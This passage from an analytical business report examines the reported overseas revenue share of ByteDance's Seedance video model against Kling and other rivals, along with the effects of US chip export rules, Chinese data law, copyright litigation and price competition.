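The two percentages may also cover different products. Kling's revenue includes subscriptions, while Seedance's 50% may cover only sales to companies. A fair comparison would use API sales for both, or add revenue from Dreamina, Jimeng and the relevant part of CapCut to Seedance's total.

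### What a filing guarantees

A company that files a figure with a stock exchange must do so under its own name and state the period it covers, and Kuaishou's directors can face penalties if they knowingly publish a false one. The Hong Kong exchange doesn't check the figures, and every filing opens with a notice that the exchange takes no responsibility for their accuracy. An unnamed source has none of these obligations, and the source of the Seedance figures left out the period, the currency and the definition.

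PricewaterhouseCoopers audited Kuaishou's 2025 accounts, testing whether they were free of errors large enough to mislead investors. The audit supports the group's total revenue figure of 142.8 billion yuan much better than it supports Kling's. Auditors often start from a threshold for such errors of about 5% of pre-tax profit. For Kuaishou, that would be 1.02 billion yuan, nearly as much as Kling's revenue for the whole year. PricewaterhouseCoopers may have used a lower threshold, but Kling was a very small part of what it had to check.

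Kling's quarterly revenue is also outside the audited accounts. Kuaishou reports it in management's commentary, and labels the Kling figures in the July filing as unaudited. Both sets of figures are still much better evidence than the Seedance figures, because a named company published them and would have to correct any errors.

A figure reported in the press can differ from the one later filed, as Kling's valuation did. In early June, *Kuaishou's Kling AI seeks first pre-IPO financing for US$18 billion pre-money valuation* (Leung, 2026) cited Chinese media reports that investors would value Kling at $18 billion before adding their own money. The July filing put that valuation at $15 billion, with up to $3 billion of new investment bringing it to as much as $18 billion. Either the price fell during the talks, or someone mistook the valuation after the investment for the one before it. The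 50% share could also be a correct number with the wrong definition, for example if it was really a share of API sales.

Kling may publish better figures next year. It plans to apply for its own Hong Kong listing in early 2027, according to KrASIA. International accounting rules require companies that are listed or applying to list to report domestic and foreign revenue separately and explain how they assign sales to countries. If Kling follows these rules, its listing document should show whether Zhao's figure was right.

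MiniMax, which makes the video model Hailuo, is already listed in Hong Kong but is a weaker comparison. It listed as a "pre-commercial" company, meaning its revenue in the latest audited year was below the exchange's threshold for technology companies of HK$250 million (about $32 million). The whole company's revenue was therefore much smaller than Kling's is now. MiniMax also sells language models and chat apps, whose customers may live in different places from Hailuo's, so only a separate regional split for Hailuo would be useful. Even that split would need careful interpretation, because Hailuo reaches Western creators partly through other companies' products, such as the video editor VEED, according to Sacra.

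### ByteDance and Kuaishou as groups

Seedance's reported 50% overseas share is higher than that of ByteDance as a whole. The group's share rose from roughly 25% in 2024 to a record of more than 30% in 2025, according to *ByteDance's overseas revenue surges, but profits hit by AI spending* (Li, 2026). That China Daily article relays Chinese media reports, so these figures are also unaudited and second-hand.

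The figures are at least consistent with each other. Li reports that overseas revenue grew by nearly 50% and domestic revenue by about 20%. That growth would have raised an overseas share of exactly 25% to 29.4%, and a share of 26%, which still counts as "roughly 25%", to 30.5%.

The growth came mainly from TikTok Shop, where the value of goods sold rose by nearly 70%. Most of that money goes to the sellers, but ByteDance earns commissions and advertising fees from them. Selling goods in a new country takes local merchants, warehouses and delivery, whereas a company in Brazil can start using Seedance as soon as BytePlus gives it an API key. So it isn't surprising that Seedance's foreign share overtook the group's within months.

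The same pattern is stronger at Kuaishou, Kling's parent. Kuaishou's overseas segment supplied 3.6% of group revenue in 2025. Kuaishou may have counted all of Kling's revenue as domestic, but adding three-quarters of it to the overseas segment would raise that share to only 4.1%. If 赵 is right about Kling, its foreign share is many times Kuaishou's, while Seedance's is less than twice ByteDance's.

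Seedance's higher share is therefore weak evidence that ByteDance has done something unusual abroad. Both parent companies earn most of their money from Chinese apps with hundreds of millions of users, so almost any AI model that sold well abroad would have a higher overseas share than they do.

### Second place behind Google's Veo

In July, Cheng reported that Seedance 2.0 ranked second in the world by market share, behind Google's Veo, which held nearly half the market. Volcano Engine aimed for first place in the second half of the year. Cheng did not give a source for the ranking or define market share. Volcano Engine had recently begun to track its models' market share by region, so the ranking may be its own estimate.

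Market share could mean a share of revenue, video generated, requests or users, and the choice makes a large difference. If Veo and Seedance earned equal revenue at the summer prices of $24 a minute for standard Veo and about $9 for Seedance, Seedance would have generated more than two and a half times as much video. A count of users might favour Google, which can offer Veo to people who already use its other products.

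If the ranking refers to revenue, Kling's results allow a rough check. Kling earned 283 million yuan a month, and 36Kr's sources estimated that Seedance earned 1 billion. If that estimate is right and Veo had 48% of the market, Kling and Seedance together had at most 52%. The whole market was then worth at least 2.47 billion yuan a month, and Veo earned at least 1.18 billion, or about $175 million. If Seedance earned only 500 million yuan, Veo's minimum would be about 720 million.

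Google is large enough that either amount is possible. But it can include Veo in wider cloud contracts, as Sacra points out, so even Google might struggle to give a single figure for Veo's revenue. An outsider would have to guess how much of each contract to count.

Higgsfield, which resells other companies' models, had annualized revenue of $1 billion in September, about twice Kling's. Part of that money goes to those companies, so adding Higgsfield's revenue to theirs would count that part twice.

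People in the industry use the term loosely. In the same article, the marketing head of a video company also told 36Kr that Kling once held nearly 80% of the video generation market. That may have been true among Chinese production companies, but it is hard to believe worldwide, since Google, Runway and others were also selling video models at the time.

Kling's quarterly revenue is newer but indirect evidence. If the brokers' forecast was right, Kling earned about the same in the third quarter as in the second, while Higgsfield's revenue doubled between June and September. Kling must have lost share if the overall market grew in that time. The figures don't show whether Seedance, Veo or a cheaper model gained any share Kling lost. A reseller such as Higgsfield could help answer this by publishing how its customers divide their spending among models, though its customers may not be typical.

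### How a lower share can mean higher sales abroad

An overseas share depends on sales at home as much as on sales abroad. The table compares two invented companies.

| | Revenue in China | Revenue overseas | Overseas share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 75 | 225 | 75% |
| Company B | 500 | 500 | 50% |

Company B has the lower overseas share but earns more than twice as much overseas. If it lost four-fifths of its Chinese sales, its overseas share would rise to 83% with no increase in overseas sales.

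Kling and Seedance probably resemble these two companies. Kling earned about 212 million yuan a month abroad in the second and third quarters, which was 75% of its monthly total of 283 million. Seedance, with a 50% share, would earn less abroad than Kling only if its total revenue was below 425 million yuan a month. The calculation from Volcano Engine's sales target gave a monthly average of about 700 million yuan for 2026, and most other published estimates are higher.

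At 700 million yuan a month, Seedance would earn 350 million abroad, about 1.7 times as much as Kling. It would earn the same amount in China, more than four times the 71 million to 85 million Kling would earn there. On these numbers, Seedance's overseas share is lower than Kling's because its lead over Kling is larger in China than abroad.

Tencent's behaviour supports this explanation. Tencent is a major shareholder in Kuaishou, and two companies it controls agreed in July to invest about 1.36 billion yuan in Kling, according to Kuaishou. Four months later, 36Kr's source ranked Tencent among Seedance's top three customers in China. Tencent may well use both models, but such heavy spending on Seedance by a Kling investor suggests that Seedance is strong in China.

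Seedance's success in China may even have raised Kling's overseas share. For example, if Kling earned 60 units of revenue abroad and 40 in China, then lost 15 of the Chinese units to Seedance, its overseas share would rise from 60% to 71%, which is within 赵's range. Its foreign sales would not have changed, and its total revenue would have fallen.

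## Chip rules, data law and cheaper rivals

The overseas share changes only when something affects one market more than the other. Starting from an even split, a 20% fall in overseas revenue alone would cut the share to 44%, while the same fall in Chinese revenue alone would raise it to 56%. The newest threat, a US export rule that took effect 16 days after 36Kr's report, is mainly to overseas revenue.

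### The November chip rule

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Since 2023, sellers have also needed a licence to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The government confirmed this requirement in May, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). ByteDance therefore couldn't freely buy Nvidia's best chips for a data centre of its own in Malaysia, but it could rent them there from a non-Chinese owner.

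The new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, restricts such rentals. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. ByteDance's holding company is registered in the Cayman Islands, but its headquarters are in Beijing, so BytePlus's Singapore address doesn't exempt it.

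The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates it to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The two figures are consistent if one newer chip counts for slightly more than two older ones.

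Renting through an intermediary doesn't avoid the limit. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator also needs permission if it starts renting already installed chips to a Chinese company above the limit. Data centres that share workloads count together, so ByteDance would gain little by spreading its rentals over several connected sites.

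The licence requirement exempts computing used only for systems that rank or recommend content, which could help TikTok. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the exemption excludes any system that generates new content, so Seedance can't qualify. Data centres inside the United States appear to fall outside the requirement, which concerns chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. ByteDance could try to rent computing there if it found an American operator willing to take the political risk.

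### Seedance's computing abroad

In March, the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, owned by the Singapore-based company Aolani Cloud. That is more than 100 times the new limit. ByteDance wanted the chips partly to serve its AI customers worldwide, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. It was also considering over 7,000 B200 chips in Indonesia, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*.

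These reports don't establish that Seedance runs on the rented chips, but a rough calculation suggests that serving its foreign customers would take far more than 330 of them. At the low end of the earlier illustration, Seedance earns $120 million a month abroad. The two margin estimates put the cost of running the service at 10% to 30% of revenue, or $12 million to $36 million a month. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per advanced chip, that would pay for roughly 5,500 to 16,500 chips. If overseas revenue were a tenth as large, the lower estimate would still be about 550.

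Estimates of ByteDance's total presence in the region are less useful. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites industry and government sources who said that ByteDance leases about 90% of the computing capacity in Johor, Malaysia's main data centre hub. But one source said that TikTok's space at DayOne, a large operator there, holds ordinary processors rather than AI chips, so ByteDance could lose access to Nvidia chips in Johor and still keep much of that space.

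The rule has already slowed expansion. Banks paused work on a $480 million loan to Aolani for chips that ByteDance would use in Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance*. The loan would pay for about 6,900 chips at the March plan's reported cost of about $69,000 per chip, including surrounding equipment. Aolani said it was working with regulators to complete the project within the rules. Some lenders have also delayed a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres, another ByteDance supplier, according to NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs*.

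Existing capacity is at risk from 17 February 2027, when the 90-day period BIS has given current operators to obtain a licence ends. BIS will judge applications case by case but hasn't explained what happens to an operator that applies and gets no answer in time, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes. Some operators may already have needed a licence. According to WilmerHale, BIS maintains that an older rule required one wherever a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing.

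The rule could also fail in court. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it clearer authority. The House passed the bill in January, but it hasn't become law. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule.

If the rule holds and BIS refuses licences, BytePlus would have less computing to sell, which would lower overseas revenue but not affect Chinese revenue at first. Higher rents would matter less than a shortage, since a business with a margin of 70% or more can absorb a large rise in costs. Later, ByteDance could also lose chips it uses for research abroad, and if its next model were weaker as a result, it would sell less well in both markets. Cheng reports that ByteDance gives its language models priority over Seedance when allocating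 training chips, so a shortage might affect Seedance early.

### Serving foreign customers with Chinese chips

ByteDance could instead generate foreign customers' videos in China. An entrepreneur told 36Kr that Chinese chips can do this work, and based the argument on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip fetches data from its memory.

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip must fetch a large part of the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, so memory speed usually determines how fast the model can write. Seedance instead uses diffusion, which starts with random noise and refines all the frames of a clip together over many passes. The chip uses each parameter it fetches in calculations on thousands of pieces of the picture, so calculation speed becomes the main limit.

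This makes chips with slow memory usable, but not fast. In November 2025, Asia Financial's *Nvidia’s Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI* described Chinese chips as weaker than even Nvidia's less advanced models, so ByteDance would need more of them to generate the same amount of video. The same article relays a report that Chinese regulators had barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres, which would have given the company good reason to learn how to use Chinese ones.

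Distance is no obstacle to serving overseas customers from China, because a customer who waits minutes for a clip won't notice the fraction of a second it takes to send a request there. But to serve customers whose material must stay outside China, ByteDance would have to install Chinese chips abroad. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" US export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A Malaysian operator that also depends on Nvidia might well refuse to host Huawei's chips.

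Chinese chips therefore protect sales to the foreign customers who care least about where their data goes. If ByteDance served those customers from China without adding capacity, Chinese customers could face longer queues. Revenue would then fall in both markets, and the overseas share would fall less than if the shortage affected only overseas customers.

### The National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, in force since 2017, requires all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they know about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request that help. People who obstruct the agencies can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect people's lawful rights, but the law doesn't give companies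 a way to contest a request in court before complying.

ByteDance's staff and companies in China plainly fall under this law. It is less clear whether BytePlus's Singapore company does, but that matters little if engineers in China can open its customers' files.

The customers who benefit most from Seedance also have the most to lose from misuse of their data. Version 2.5 accepts dozens of images, clips and recordings as references, which for a studio could include unreleased footage or character designs. Chinese intelligence agencies have little obvious interest in such material, and a producer might reasonably worry more that ByteDance would train on it or that an employee would leak it. But Chinese law still makes it harder for ByteDance to give a guarantee that a foreign lawyer will accept.

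ByteDance's best-known answers concern TikTok. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, told the US Congress in March 2023 that TikTok had never shared American users' data with the Chinese government and would refuse if asked. China's Foreign Ministry said the same month that the government doesn't ask companies to break local law by handing over data held abroad. BytePlus can also show customers its DNV security certificate. The certificate is evidence that an outside auditor checked BytePlus's procedures, but it can't exempt ByteDance from Chinese law.

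ByteDance's record weakens these assurances. In May 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, mostly for failing to show that European data was adequately protected when staff in China viewed it remotely. TikTok had told the regulator that it stored none of this data in China, then disclosed that it had found some there. TikTok said it would appeal.

A cautious studio would want a contract that bans training on its files, a record of everyone who opens them, and processing outside China. Processing outside China needs the computing capacity that the chip rule restricts. Buying access through Higgsfield or Cloudflare doesn't remove the need for these safeguards, because Seedance is a closed model and the studio's files still go to servers that ByteDance owns or rents.

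Worries about data can lower overseas revenue but not domestic revenue. They existed long before November, though, and the overseas share still reached 50%. Unless customers learn of a serious leak, these worries are more likely to keep new studios away than to make existing customers leave.

### Lawsuits and Congress

The MPA's memorandum with ByteDance, which covers copyright safeguards, probably doesn't prevent a studio from suing. Under US law, only the owner of a copyright or of an exclusive right in it can sue for infringement, so the MPA couldn't waive the studios' claims without their consent. No such waiver appears in the published accounts of the memorandum. The studios generally have three years to sue, or until early 2029 for the February 2026 clips.

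The February letters are the only known steps studios have taken against Seedance. But in September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued another Chinese company, MiniMax, in California over its Hailuo video service.

A case against ByteDance could depend on how it obtained its training material. People familiar with the work told 36Kr that the Seedance team used almost no video from Douyin and bought large quantities of film and television instead. Buying a copy isn't the same as getting permission to train on it, though it may help ByteDance's defense. In June 2025, a US judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but did not allow it to keep a library of pirated ones. A ByteDance data employee also said that the team screen-recorded video games. Most game publishers don't belong to the MPA, so its memorandum doesn't protect ByteDance from them.

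In Congress, the action aimed directly at Seedance, the letter from two senators in March, had no legal force. A wider measure could do more damage. US policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese AI models since July, when the Chinese company Moonshot launched a strong new language model, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

A US ban or court order would cut only overseas revenue. If American accounts supplied a hypothetical 30% of that revenue, losing all of them would reduce the overseas share from 50% to 41%. The loss would include sales to Higgsfield's customers in Europe and elsewhere, because Higgsfield is an American company.

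### MiniMax's H3, Kling and Google

MiniMax charged 0.8 yuan a second for H3 at its launch. That was slightly more than half of Seedance 2.5's list price of 1.51 yuan a second at 720p, and about a quarter of its 1080p price, which comes to 3.4 yuan a second at the same token rate. 赵 put H3's price at about a twelfth of Seedance 2.5's, which would mean Seedance 2.5 cost about 9.6 yuan a second. That is too high for 720p or 1080p, but 赵 may have been comparing H3 with 4K video, which costs far more per second.

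Discounts have narrowed the gap further. In September, a Chinese reseller quoted prices as low as 0.52 yuan a second for Seedance 2.0, less than H3 cost at launch. By late October, H3's price abroad had fallen to $4.80 a minute, or about 0.54 yuan a second.

H3's open weights may matter more than its price. MiniMax has published the trained model, so a studio with suitable chips can run it on its own servers and send nothing to China. A foreign cloud company can offer it too, and doesn't appear to need a licence under the new chip rule, since it would be supplying computing to its own customers rather than to a Chinese company. H3 therefore avoids two of Seedance's main difficulties abroad, although a studio running it in-house could still face copyright claims over its output.

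赵 cites early users who preferred Seedance 2.5 for long projects with many references and revisions, and H3 for short clips built on one clear idea. Many advertisements are short clips of this kind, so Seedance could lose sales through Higgsfield to H3. Higgsfield listed H3 before Seedance 2.5, and its customers can easily try a rival by sending one request to several models and keeping the best result.

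Customers in China can also switch models quickly. Before Seedance 2.0 came out, video producers divided their work among several models, with Kling getting the largest share. After the release, Seedance 2.0's share of calls on one leading video company's platform approached 70%, and a drama producer told 36Kr that it had put 90% of its production on the model. Kling responded with discounts of 20% to 30%, according to Cheng, and launched version 4.0 in October. Like H3, Kling competes with Seedance both in China and overseas, so its gains could raise or lower Seedance's overseas share.

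Google's gains would lower Seedance's overseas share of revenue. Google doesn't offer its Gemini models in mainland China, so any revenue it takes from Seedance comes from abroad. By October, its Gemini Omni Flash was nearly tied with Seedance 2.0 in quality and cost less than half as much at 1080p. The chip rule would also strengthen Google's position, because it restricts Kling and MiniMax as well as ByteDance, but not an American company serving its own customers.

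Prepaid contracts protect part of Seedance's revenue in China for now. The drama producers that prepaid at least 10 million yuan in March and April have committed that money even if H3 or Kling charges less. Their one-year terms end next spring, a few weeks after the chip rule's February deadline. If many of them then switch to a cheaper model, the overseas share could rise above 50% even if BytePlus doesn't sell any more video.
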